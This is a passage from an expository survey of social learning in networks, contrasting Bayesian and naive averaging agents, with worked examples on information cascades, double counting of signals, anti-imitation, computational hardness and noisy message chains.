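# Naive and Bayesian Learning in Social Networks

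## What does it mean for a group to pool what its members know?

Social learning is the process by which people revise their beliefs after watching what others do, seeing the results, or talking with them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give examples where the stakes are high. Patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did so, and employers read a gap in a job history as a sign that other employers have already rejected the applicant. It is reasonable to take these earlier decisions seriously, since the people who made them may have known something relevant. But those people may also have been relying on earlier decisions, in which case a long string of refusals can stem from one person's judgement.

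Mathematical models of social learning describe what people end up believing when each has a little evidence about some question and they observe one another through a social network. Since the early 1990s, economists have mostly assumed Bayesian agents, who work out where each piece of information came from and weigh it correctly. Sociologists started earlier, with agents who follow a simple rule. In the best-known rule, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, each person repeatedly averages her neighbours' opinions. Many economists now also use such rules, and much of the theory concerns how far these rules fall short of Bayesian reasoning.

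### State, signals and network

The group wants to learn the state, an unknown fact that is the same for everybody. In the simplest models, the state is either A or B, and everyone initially considers them equally likely. For example, A might mean that the new seed variety is better than the old one. In other models, the state is a number, such as the yield of the new seed, and each person starts with an estimate equal to the true number plus noise that averages zero.

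Each person also receives a private signal, which is noisy evidence that only she sees. Models usually assume that these signals are independent given the state, as *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) does for most of its survey. Once we know whether the new seed is better, for example, one farmer's harvest on a trial plot does not help predict another's. The assumption covers only the signals. When people watch one another, their opinions begin to depend on some of the same signals, which causes most of the difficulties in this subject.

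The network determines who observes whom. A person's neighbours are the people she observes. Observation can be one-way, as when thousands of people read a columnist who reads none of them. Many results require a strongly connected network, in which a chain of observation leads from any person to any other.

### Bayes' rule as addition

Suppose a signal in favour of A appears with probability 2/3 when A is true and 1/3 when B is true. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, so someone who starts at even odds and sees this signal moves to 2 to 1 for A. A second independent signal favouring A moves her to 4 to 1. If the second signal favoured B instead, she would return to even odds.

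Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds of A is the logarithm of P(A)/P(B). It is zero at even odds and positive when A is the likelier state, and for n independent signals

log-odds after = log-odds before + λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ, where λᵢ = log [P(signal i | A) / P(signal i | B)].

Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, writes each agent's private information in this form. A log-odds of z corresponds to a probability of e^z/(1 + e^z). If all signals are equally strong, only the difference between the number of signals for A and the number for B matters. Five signals for A and three for B justify the same belief in A as two signals for A alone, which is odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent.

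Every signal enters the sum with a weight of one, no matter who held it or when it arrived. We can then describe mistakes as incorrect weights. A person who hears about a signal twice without realising it gives that signal a weight of two, and a signal that never reaches her has a weight of zero.

### What people see of one another

Hardly anyone sees other people's signals directly. In some models people see their neighbours' beliefs, for instance because they tell each other their probabilities. In others they see only actions, such as which restaurant a person entered or whether she bought the seed. An action usually carries less information than a belief, since a buyer who is 55 percent sure and one who is 99 percent sure do the same thing. How much less depends on the options people have. Mossel and Tamuz contrast a trader's bid, which can show exactly what she thinks an asset is worth,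 with a choice that shows only whether she thinks it is overpriced. If people choose a number between 0 and 1 and are penalised by the square of its distance from the state (coded as 0 or 1), each will choose her probability that the state is 1, and actions will carry as much information as beliefs.

Coarse actions can hide evidence even when everyone reasons perfectly. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, work through a case with three Bayesian agents, here called Ruth, Sam and Tess, who act in turn. Each receives a signal that is right nine times in ten and tries to match the state by choosing "high" or "low". Anyone whose evidence is balanced chooses low. When Ruth's signal is low and the other two are high, the outcome depends on whether Sam sees Ruth's choice. If he doesn't, he chooses high, and Tess, who sees both choices, can count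 two high signals against one low and choose high herself. If he does, his signal and Ruth's balance out, so he chooses low. Tess then sees two low choices and cannot tell what Sam's signal was, so she also chooses low, although the three signals together favour high. The extra link from Sam to Ruth therefore hides Sam's signal from Tess, which would not happen if people could see signals rather than actions.

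Observing payoffs, unlike exchanging opinions, gives a group new evidence about the world. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) draw a contrast with earlier work by Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, whose agents see how well their neighbours' choices turn out. In that setting, one stubborn person who keeps planting a new seed can be enough to spread the discovery. Her neighbours watch the harvests, learn what the seed is worth and adopt it if it is better, and their own neighbours then learn from them. When people start with one noisy signal each and exchange only opinions, no such discovery can occur, because the group has all its evidence from the start and can only combine it.

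Models also differ in timing. In one large class, each person acts once, in sequence, so information flows from earlier to later people. In the other, people revise their opinions repeatedly, and a person's view can reach her neighbour and return to her as if it were new information. Some of these models also give people new private signals every period. A result from one setting may well fail in another, so it is worth checking what any theorem about social learning assumes about who moves when and what they see.

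### Bayesian and naive agents

A Bayesian agent knows how signals arise, what the network looks like and how the others reason, and she applies Bayes' rule to everything she has seen. Mueller-Frank and Neri (2021), in *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks*, consider these demanding assumptions a severe weakness of the approach, especially when people interact repeatedly in a network where they do not all see one another. Each person must then infer the signals of people she has never observed from the behaviour of people who were making the same kind of inference.

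A naive agent uses a simple rule that does not correct for how others formed their views. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the underlying error persuasion bias, the failure to account for possible repetition in what one hears. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, define it precisely for people who act in sequence. Their naive agent responds sensibly to her beliefs, but she treats each predecessor as if he had followed only his own signal. Eyster and Rabin think people make this error because they don't consider what their predecessors had observed, not because they believe others are stupid.

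Mossel and Tamuz note that both approaches have been defended for their simplicity. Those who favour simple rules say that such rules require fewer assumptions about the human mind. Bayesians answer that there are so many simple rules that a modeller can get whatever result she likes by choosing among them. The Bayesians' worry seems fair, and Mueller-Frank and Neri share some of it, since they regard the choice of a weighted average, in particular, as somewhat arbitrary. It is a reason to ask which conclusions hold under different rules, and which rules people actually use.

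### When has a group aggregated its information?

For a group of fixed size, aggregation means that everyone comes to hold the belief that all the private signals together would justify. On the log-odds scale, each person ends up with the sum of all the signals, each with a weight of one. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (2022) compares the belief agents settle on with the Bayesian belief given every signal. When people see only actions, the corresponding test is whether they settle on the action they would take if all signals were public, as in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012). Mueller-Frank and Neri use a slightly weaker standard, the best action given everybody's first choice, because first choices may not reveal all the information in the signals.

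Perfect aggregation does not guarantee that a small group is right. Three signals that are each correct with probability 2/3 will all be wrong one time in 27. In a large population, however, the law of large numbers makes the combined evidence close to conclusive, and the natural standard becomes the truth itself. Golub and Jackson consider a sequence of ever larger networks and call it wise if

maxᵢ |pᵢ(∞) − μ| → 0 in probability as n → ∞,

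where μ is the true state, n the number of people and pᵢ(∞) the belief that person i reaches in the long run. The maximum means that even the person who is furthest off must come close to the truth. There are two limits here, and their order matters: time runs on first, within a network of fixed size, and only then does the network grow. For people who act once each in a sequence, Sadler, in *Social Learning*, a set of lecture notes, uses a simpler definition, that the probability of a correct choice by the nth person tends to one as n grows.

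The large-population standard is easier to meet than the fixed-group standard. A rule might lead everyone to an average that gives some people's initial estimates slightly too much weight. In a group of ten this wastes information, because those people's errors count for more than they should, but in a group of ten million it may not matter, provided that no one's estimate keeps a substantial share of the total weight. Golub and Jackson make this point against a more pessimistic reading of DeMarzo and colleagues, who had found that averaging is optimal in a fixed group only if the weights satisfy an exact condition that a small change would break.

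Neither definition measures how much information a group loses when it falls short. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (2019) offers a measure that expresses the accuracy of a person's belief as a number of independent signals. If the hundredth person in a sequence is only as well informed as someone with three independent signals, social learning has aggregated three signals by her turn, and the rest are wasted.

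### Agreement and speed

If everyone in a group holds the belief that all the signals justify, then everyone agrees, but a group can also agree without having pooled its information. Mossel and Tamuz give an example in which the first hundred members of a population form a "Senate". The senators pool their signals perfectly and announce the likelier state. Each other person sees that announcement and her own signal, which is right with probability 2/3. One signal is too weak to outweigh the Senate's announcement, so everyone chooses the same action. The chance that they are all wrong is small, but it is the same for a population of a thousand as for a billion, because the signals outside the Senate never affect anyone's choice.

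People can even agree without learning anything from each other. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private, and the state is whether the coins match. Each puts the probability of a match at one half and hears the other say the same, so they agree from the start and never learn the state, although their two signals together determine it. This example, also from Mossel and Tamuz, requires signals that are not independent given the state, since either coin reveals the other once the coins are known to match.

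Speed is a separate matter. Brandl measures it by the rate r at which the probability of a mistake falls, so that the probability of a wrong action after t periods is roughly e^(−rt). This rate is of interest when people keep receiving new signals and would eventually learn the truth even on their own. If each person has only one signal, a group can quickly agree on something false. For example, a society in which everyone, including the leader, adopts the leader's opinion reaches consensus in one round, as does a society in which everyone adopts the equally weighted average of all opinions. In a large population, the average will be very close to the truth, while the leader's followers will share whatever error the leader started with.

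### Three people and a signal that counts twice

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess now announce beliefs instead of choosing actions. Each has a signal with odds of 2 to 1, Ruth's in favour of A and Sam's and Tess's in favour of B. They speak in that order, and each hears everything said before. The pooled evidence is one signal for A and two for B, so the odds for A should end at 1 to 2.

Ruth announces 2 to 1. Sam multiplies her odds by his own 1 to 2 and announces 1 to 1. This is correct because Ruth had nobody to listen to, so her belief was just her signal. Tess hears both announcements. If she is Bayesian, she realises that Sam's belief already contains Ruth's signal, so she ignores Ruth's announcement and multiplies Sam's 1 to 1 by her own 1 to 2, which gives the correct answer of 1 to 2. If she is naive, she treats each announcement as if it were only that person's signal and multiplies all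 three numbers: 2/1 × 1/1 × 1/2 = 1.

| Speaker | Own signal, A to B | Correct belief | Belief with a naive Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Sam | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Tess | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 |

In log-odds, the correct total is λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃, but the naive Tess computes 2λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ because she counts Ruth's signal twice, once from Ruth and once as part of Sam's belief. This gives her two signals' worth of evidence for A and two for B, so she is undecided when she should think B twice as likely as A.

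The same habit can be harmless. If Sam had not heard Ruth, his announcement would have reflected only his own signal, and Tess would have been right to take everyone at face value. If all three signals had favoured A, a naive Tess would have announced 16 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, which is too confident but on the correct side. And if every signal in a population were counted equally often, the total would be too large but still have the right sign. In other cases the error grows. A fourth speaker who reads the three announcements as Tess did will count Ruth's signal four times and Sam's only twice, and if Ruth happened to be wrong, it is not obvious that later evidence will ever correct the error. When does such double counting affect what a population finally believes?

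## How well do fully Bayesian agents learn from one another?

Bayesian agents never count a signal twice, so their performance is the natural benchmark for measuring how much double counting harms learning. They can still fail to learn, because a person who sensibly follows others stops revealing what she knows. This happens even in the simplest setting, where people choose one after another and see every earlier choice.

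### How a rational herd starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 percent chance that A is better, and has an equally reliable private signal. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first, and she goes to A. The second person infers her signal from her choice. It cancels his own, so he falls back on the initial 51 percent and also goes to A. He would have gone there with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position as he was. All 100 people end up at A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

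If the second person had followed his own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after her. He did what was best for himself by following the first person, but this hurt everyone behind him. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out how often this goes wrong. In its model, A and B are equally likely at the start, and each signal is right with probability p. The first person follows her signal. The second makes the same choice if his signal agrees with hers and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two chose differently, the third person is in the same position as the first. If they chose the same, the third person copies them even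 when her own signal disagrees, because the second person probably had a matching signal. Her choice then reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth person learns no more from earlier choices than she did and copies too. Everyone after that does the same, in an information cascade that lasts forever in this model.

Cascades start quickly. The probability that none has begun after n people (for even n) is (p − p²)^(n/2), which is below 0.1 percent after ten people even if the signals are almost worthless. The probability that the cascade is on the correct action is

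p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

When each person's signal is right two times in three, a long queue settles on the correct choice with probability 5/7, or about 71 percent. A person who ignored everyone else would be right 67 percent of the time, so a queue of a million people does hardly better than one person alone. When signals are right nine times in ten, the queue settles on the correct choice 94 percent of the time.

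### Wrong, but not confidently wrong

People in a cascade know that it reflects little information. Suppose again that p = 2/3, and that the first two people chose A. This happens with probability 5/9 if A is true and 2/9 if B is true, so before considering her own signal, the third person should put the odds of A at 5 to 2. That is a probability of 5/7, which is also how often cascades are correct. If her signal favours B, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and she still chooses A. Later choices carry no information, so people further down the queue are no more confident than the third person would be with the same signal.

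The match between confidence and accuracy holds for every Bayesian agent whose model of the world is right. Let L be the probability of everything she has observed if B is true, divided by its probability if A is true. When A is in fact true, the average value of L is

Σ P(observation | A) × P(observation | B) / P(observation | A) = Σ P(observation | B) = 1.

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1/k chance of reaching k. If both states were equally likely at the start, she therefore has at most a 1 in 99 chance of coming to think the false state 99 times as likely as the true one. A herd of Bayesian agents can be wrong two times in seven, as here, but then its members are only about 71 percent sure. If they are 99 percent sure, they are wrong about one time in a hundred. Mislearning, which means becoming certain of a false state, has probability zero.

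Low confidence also makes these herds fragile, and Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain fads. Suppose a newspaper publishes one piece of evidence for B, as strong as one private signal. The odds for A drop from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next person whose own signal favours B will choose B, however many people chose A before her.

### Signals strong enough to break a herd

A cascade can last forever only if no private signal is strong enough to outweigh it. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen (2000) therefore distinguished between bounded signals, whose strength has an upper limit, and unbounded signals, which can be strong enough to reverse any odds, however extreme. A measurement with normally distributed noise is an unbounded signal, because a sufficiently extreme reading can provide evidence of any strength. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues,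 2008) recounts Smith and Sørensen's proof that when everyone sees all earlier choices, the probability of a correct choice tends to one if and only if signals are unbounded.

The idea of the proof is to track Lₙ, the ratio for the false state against the true one after the first n choices. This ratio is never negative, and its expected next value equals its current value, so by the martingale convergence theorem it converges to a finite limit. That rules out certainty in the false state, which would require the ratio to go to infinity. With unbounded signals, the limit can't be positive either, because at any positive ratio some signals would still lead people to break with the herd, so each choice would still carry information and move the ratio. The limit must therefore be zero, which means certainty in the truth. With bounded signals, the ratio can settle at a positive number because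 choices can stop carrying information, as happens in a cascade.

A herd on the wrong action therefore ends when someone gets a strong enough signal to act against it. Her successor then has good reason to follow her, even if a thousand people before her conformed, because she saw all the earlier actions he can see and also had her own signal. Smith and Sørensen call this the overturning principle.

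It is not clear which kind of signal is more realistic. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the question partly empirical and partly a matter of interpretation. A farmer with one trial plot probably has a bounded signal about a new seed, but in a large population a few people may have nearly decisive evidence.

### Seeing only part of the past

Acemoglu and colleagues let each person see a fixed or random selection of her predecessors. She knows who they are and how such selections arise, but not whom anyone else happened to see. The main obstacle to learning in such networks is an excessively influential group. This is a finite group such that infinitely many later people have at least some fixed chance of seeing nobody outside it. The "Senate" of the previous section is one. Its members have only finitely many signals between them, so people who see nobody else will keep making mistakes. A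 network has no such group if, for every K,

P(the latest person whom n sees is one of the first K) → 0 as n → ∞.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if this condition holds and signals are unbounded, the probability of a correct choice tends to one. People no longer share a history, so the argument about Lₙ fails, and the proof uses the improvement principle instead. Suppose a person sees one predecessor who is right 90 percent of the time. She could match his accuracy by always copying him, but she does better if she copies him unless her own signal points the other way at odds of more than 9 to 1, which sometimes happens with unbounded signals. A Bayesian agent does at least as well as this rule, and seeing more people can't hurt her, because she could ignore them. Accuracy therefore rises from each person to those who observe her, and the gains don't shrink to zero until accuracy reaches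 100 percent. In a network without an excessively influential group, the chains of observation keep getting longer, so the gains accumulate.

The condition is easy to meet. It holds in a queue where each person sees only the one in front, and in a network where everyone sees the very first person and one random predecessor. Even though the first person is overrepresented in that network, Bayesian agents know that everyone else has seen her too, and they discount her accordingly. If person n instead sees each predecessor independently with probability A/(n − 1)^C, learning succeeds when C is below 1 and fails otherwise. At C = 1, people see A predecessors on average however long the history is, so there is always a chance of roughly e^(−A) of seeing nobody. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) extends the improvement argument from two states and two actions to more general sets of both.

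With bounded signals, learning fails in the most familiar networks, including those where everyone sees all predecessors and those where everyone sees at most one. But Acemoglu and colleagues were surprised to find that learning succeeds if person n sees nobody with probability r(n) and everybody otherwise, where r(n) shrinks to zero but its sum is infinite, as with 1/n. Infinitely many people then act on their own signals alone, and later people can combine the information in those choices. The people who see nobody, whom Sadler calls sacrificial lambs, become so rare that their mistakes hardly affect average accuracy.

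All these results assume that people want the same thing. Sadler gives an example with unbounded signals in which each person sees only the one before her. Odd-numbered people choose action 1 whenever they think the probability of state 1 is above 1/5, and even-numbered people require 4/5. Copying a neighbour with a different threshold no longer guarantees the same success, and the odd-numbered people are wrong at least a quarter of the time when the state is 0. But varied preferences help in a network where everyone can see many others. If every possible threshold occurs in the population, some people will always be close enough to indifference to act on their signals, so nobody has to be prevented from seeing others' choices.

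Whether extra links help also depends on the signals. Besides the case of Ruth, Sam and Tess, in which a link hid a signal, Noguchi and colleagues study networks where some signals are conclusive, meaning they reveal the state outright, and the rest are ordinary. An initial group of "guinea pigs" acts without seeing anyone, and everyone else sees all earlier choices. If conclusive signals are rare, the last person in the queue does best when all her predecessors are guinea pigs. As conclusive signals become more common, the best number of guinea pigs falls in steps until it is best for everyone to see all earlier choices. Dense networks help because when someone breaks a long run of identical choices, later people can tell that she had a very strong signal.

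### When people keep talking

In the models so far, each person acts once, and a signal that her action doesn't reveal stays hidden. If people can respond to one another repeatedly, they have more chances to reveal what they know. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesian agents start from the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how two such agents can reach that point. They take turns stating their probabilities, each updating on what the other has just said, and the exchange always ends in agreement.

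For example, suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9, and Ruth and Sam want to know whether it is 3 or 4. Ruth learns only whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Sam learns only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or is 9. The number is 1. Ruth says the probability that it is 3 or 4 is one third, and Sam says one half. Ruth then repeats her answer. Sam can now rule out 4, because if Ruth's range had been 4–6, she would have learned from his answer that the number was 4 and said so. He too moves to one third.

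Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such a dialogue can be arbitrarily long, with both people repeating the same conflicting numbers until the last step. The probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their information directly, as with the two coins in the previous section. The two economists also show that, for almost all ways of drawing the probabilities, a single exchange is enough to reach the belief that the combined information justifies, presumably because an exact probability usually reveals the information behind it. Their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) describes a Bayesian dialogue as the prototype of a rational one.

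In *Bayesian learning in social networks*, Gale and Kariv (2003) studied people who see only each other's actions. They found that if the network is suitably connected, everyone ends up choosing the same action after finitely many rounds, although their beliefs may still differ. Their actions converge because anyone who saw a neighbour consistently do better could copy him.

When the state is a number and people announce their estimates, Bayesian agents do as well as possible. DeMarzo and colleagues showed that they pool all their signals in a finite number of rounds if the network is strongly connected and the noise is normally distributed. Suppose, for simplicity, that all n signals are equally precise. Every estimate is a weighted average of the signals, with weights that a Bayesian agent can calculate from the network, so each announcement is a linear equation in the n signals. Once a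 round passes in which nobody learns a new independent equation, no estimate will change again. Each agent can learn at most n such equations, so this must happen within n² rounds.

At that point everyone agrees. Each person's estimate is at least as accurate as her neighbours', since she could adopt theirs, so in a strongly connected network all estimates are equally accurate. If two neighbours still held different but equally accurate estimates, the one who sees the other could do better by averaging the two. The shared estimate must also weight all signals equally. If Tess's signal had too little weight, she could improve the estimate by moving it towards her signal, but her estimate is already the best she can make. The final estimate is therefore the plain average of all n signals, as aggregation requires in a group of fixed size.

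*Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* covers the harder case in which people repeatedly see only which of two actions their neighbours prefer. It assumes that observation is mutual, that the network is connected, and that no single strength of signal has a positive probability, so exact ties don't occur. Under these assumptions, everyone eventually agrees on an action, and the probability that it is the right one tends to one as the population grows. For a given population size, the same lower bound on this probability holds whatever the network's shape. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) shows that on infinite networks, if everyone agrees on an action, that action is correct.

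None of this requires unbounded signals, unlike the results for people who act once each. This is partly because everyone's first choice in repeated exchange depends only on her own signal, so every signal has some effect on what others see. In a queue where everyone sees all earlier choices, only the first person chooses this way. Mutual observation also matters, since it rules out a Senate whose members ignore everybody else.

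### Subtracting what others have already counted

To get these results, Bayesian agents must avoid double counting, and this sometimes requires them to do something that looks perverse. Take four people, i, j, k and l, who announce their log-odds in that order. Both j and k hear i, but they don't hear each other, and l hears all three. With s for each person's signal and a for each announcement:

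- aᵢ = sᵢ
- aⱼ = sᵢ + sⱼ
- aₖ = sᵢ + sₖ

The correct belief for l is the sum of all four signals. If she adds up j's and k's announcements, she has counted i's signal twice, so she must take it off once:

aₗ = aⱼ + aₖ − aᵢ + sₗ.

If j's and k's announcements stay the same, l should believe in A less the more strongly i favours it. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, call this anti-imitation. Suppose that i believes in A at 5 to 1, while j and k believe in it at only 2 to 1. Both j and k must have had evidence against A, or they would be at least as confident as i. If l has no evidence of her own, her odds on A are 2 × 2 ÷ 5, or 4 to 5, so she thinks B is more likely even though everyone she has heard favours A.

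Eyster and Rabin prove that, if people see each other's exact beliefs and can extract everything relevant from them, somebody must anti-imitate if and only if the network contains four people in this configuration. Here j and k may also have heard of i's view through others, but neither has heard of the other's. If nobody anti-imitates, nobody can rationally imitate two people who have a common source. For instance, anyone in a queue who sees all her predecessors should copy only the last of them, as the Bayesian Tess did with Sam in the previous section.

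Most other arrangements require subtraction. If each person sees everyone except her immediate predecessor, perhaps because news travels with a delay, she should ignore about a third of the people she could learn from, imitate a third and anti-imitate a third. Subtraction is also needed when people speak three at a time, each hearing all earlier rounds. If all six people in the first two rounds say that A has a probability of 60 percent, an observer should conclude that A is probably false. Each person in the second round had already heard three people say 60 percent, which is good evidence for A, so she must have had a strong contrary signal to say only 60 percent herself. The odds for A are therefore 8 to 27, or about 23 percent, which Eyster and Rabin report as 25.

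In another of their examples, a tourist sees locals queueing outside a café and then learns that the local newspaper gave it the top rating. If the review is better than she would have guessed from the queue, she should now think less of the café, because the locals have probably read it too and she can infer less from the queue about their own experience. Few tourists are likely to reason this way.

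Their medical example shows that even a large crowd's choices may deserve little weight. Doctors can choose among an unlimited number of medicines, some good and some bad. Patients recover with probability 20 percent on a good medicine and 10 percent on a bad one. Each doctor sees what earlier doctors prescribed, but not whether their patients recovered. The first doctor tries medicines until a patient recovers, then sticks with that medicine for a while. One recovery doubles the odds that it is good, and each failure multiplies them by 0.8/0.9. After six failures the odds are 2 × (8/9)⁶ ≈ 0.99 times their initial value, so an untried medicine is a slightly better bet, and she switches.

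Later doctors begin with the same medicine because the first doctor kept using it. They too would continue through five failures, so when one of them gives it to three or four patients, the others learn nothing about how those patients fared. Only a doctor with enough patients to reach a sixth failure can reveal that the medicine isn't working. In one version of the example, half of all doctors with at least one patient have a second, half of those have a third, and so on. On average, 63 doctors then try a bad medicine before one rejects it, and 31 of those 63 accept it, meaning that they give it to two or more patients without switching. A rational doctor who has seen the first doctor and 31 later ones accept the medicine should still abandon it after six failures of her own, just as the first doctor would have. When large practices are rarer, six failures of her own should outweigh about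 730 acceptances.

Early popularity even counts against a medicine here. Suppose one doctor adopted it in the first period and 11 tried it in the second, two of whom gave up after six patients each. The evidence is one recovery and 12 failures, so a third-period doctor should avoid it. Now suppose nobody used it in the first period, and in the second one doctor kept it while three dropped it after one patient each. The evidence is one recovery and three failures, and she should use it, even though fewer doctors accepted it and more rejected it than in the first case.

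Eyster and Rabin doubt that real doctors would discount their colleagues so heavily, citing the centuries in which physicians treated syphilis with mercury. They admit that mercury's effect on syphilis is surprisingly hard to judge even now, so the history illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish it. They also prove that a population that discounts others too little can become certain of a false state, which Bayesian agents never do.

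### How hard the calculation is

With four people, l needs one subtraction. In a large network with many overlapping paths, she has to work out which signals could have produced everything she has seen, given what each person had seen at each moment. Jan Hązła, Ali Jadbabaie, Elchanan Mossel and Amin Rahimian proved that this is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The problem is NP-hard whether people reveal their beliefs or only a choice between two actions. Approximation doesn't help, because even telling whether the correct belief is almost certainly A or almost certainly B is NP-hard. In further work, they proved that when people repeatedly announce the likelier state, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder still.

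These are worst-case results, and the calculations are easy for some networks. The four researchers give a fast method for transitive networks, where a person who sees someone also sees everyone that he sees. The calculations are also manageable when signals are normally distributed and people announce their estimates, because the problem reduces to linear equations. But people would have to recognise these special structures, which would require knowing the entire network. The hardness results therefore make it difficult to read Bayesian models as literal descriptions of how people think in large groups, though the models can still serve as a standard for what the available evidence would support.

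### How slowly Bayesian agents learn

Even when Bayesian agents are certain to learn the truth eventually, they may take a very long time. Matan Harel, Elchanan Mossel, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz studied people who see each other's choices and get a new private signal every period, which would be enough for each to learn the truth alone. They found that with normally distributed signals, a group of any size learns more slowly than four people who can see each other's signals.

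The reason is that agreement on a wrong action sustains itself. If everyone has wrongly chosen A for a hundred periods, each person infers that nobody else has strong evidence for B, since anyone who did would have switched. The longer the agreement lasts, the stronger the evidence she needs to switch herself. The others reason the same way, so private evidence for B accumulates without anyone else seeing it. Harel and colleagues assume that people consider only their current payoff and that everyone sees everyone else's actions. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) reports that later work found similar limits, independent of group size, for people who plan ahead and for any strongly connected network.

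Brandl and colleagues consider people who act once each and see all earlier choices. They call learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite, a definition they take from Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille. With unbounded signals, only finitely many people choose wrongly, but the expected number can still be infinite because wrong herds occasionally last extremely long. Whether learning is efficient depends on how common very strong signals are. Let F(q) be the probability that a person's signal alone leaves her with a belief in A of at most q, and suppose that F(q) shrinks like q^α as q approaches zero. Learning is efficient if α is below 1 and inefficient otherwise. It is therefore inefficient when private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (α = 1), and also when signals are normally distributed, because strong evidence is then even rarer.

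Brandl and colleagues consider a well-meaning planner who tries to speed up learning by deciding what to tell each person about earlier choices and possibly offering a payment for choosing one of the actions. They prove that, for signals of this kind, whenever learning is inefficient without intervention, no combination of disclosure and payments makes it efficient on a finite budget. The more the planner tells people about the past, the less they rely on their own signals and the less their choices reveal. If he tells them little, their choices reveal more, but they also make more mistakes. Payments for going against the herd bring out private information, but the payments have to grow as the herd becomes more convincing.

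The budget in this theorem is what the planner must be ready to pay. Actual spending can be as small as he likes, because hardly anyone takes the payment for going against a well-founded herd. A planner with unlimited credit could therefore restore efficiency at almost no expected cost. A planner could also restore it by telling people how strong a signal must be before they act on it, if they obeyed. Brandl and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is people's incentives, since the signals contain enough information and even two possible actions are enough to convey it.

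### When messages change on the way

Everyone in these models sees or hears exactly what others did. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, ask what happens when people pass messages along as in the children's game of telephone. The state is 0 or 1, and separate chains of T steps connect a Bayesian learner to independent sources. At each step, a message of 0 turns into 1 with probability μ₀₁, and a 1 turns into 0 with probability μ₁₀. In the simplest version, messages may also get lost, but equally often whatever they contain. Among the messages that arrive, the expected share of 1s is larger if the state is 1 than if it is 0, by

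(1 − μ₀₁ − μ₁₀)^T.

If the learner knows both error rates, she can detect even a tiny difference by listening to enough chains. With error rates of 5 percent, chains of 50 steps and no lost messages, the difference is about half a percentage point, and she needs tens of thousands of chains to detect it.

Now suppose that she doesn't know the error rates exactly. If the state is 1 and both rates are 5 percent, about 50.26 percent of the messages will be 1s. But she would hear the same share if the state were 0 and the rates were about 5.05 and 4.95 percent. She can't tell the two cases apart however many chains she hears from, because more chains only let her estimate the share more precisely. Jackson and colleagues prove that if she has any smooth uncertainty about the ratio of the two rates, however slight, her belief approaches her prior as the chains grow longer, no matter how fast the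 number of sources increases. The same is true if some messages are more likely than others to survive.

The theorem concerns very long chains, but over short ones a learner with a good idea of the error rates can learn a great deal. Two Bayesian agents with the same prior can therefore disagree indefinitely if one is close to the sources and the other is far away. Jackson and colleagues cite a study of online memes in which one meme was reposted more than 470,000 times and changed in about 11 percent of the copies, which suggests that long, unreliable chains are fairly common. A distant learner can do better if she knows how far each message has travelled, because comparing messages from different distances helps her estimate the error rates.

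## What happens when people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions?

A Bayesian agent has to work out how every opinion she hears came about, which can be impractical in a large network, whereas averaging requires only the opinions themselves. Under the DeGroot rule, each person assigns fixed weights to the people she listens to, possibly including herself, and in each round she adopts the weighted average of their current opinions. The psychologist John French described an early version in 1956, the mathematician Frank Harary studied it in 1959, and DeGroot stated the general form in 1974.

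If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and p(t) is the list of everyone's opinions after t rounds, then

p(t) = T p(t − 1), and so p(t) = Tᵗ p(0).

The weights in each row of T add up to one and stay the same in every round, even after a neighbour starts repeating what she heard from others.

### When opinions settle

Averaging does not always lead to agreement. If Ruth and Sam each adopt the other's last opinion, they swap opinions forever. They would converge if either of them gave some weight to her or his own previous opinion, but this isn't the only way to avoid the problem. In an example from Golub and Jackson, the weights are

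| Listener | Weight on Ruth | Weight on Sam | Weight on Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sam | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tess | 0 | 1 | 0 |

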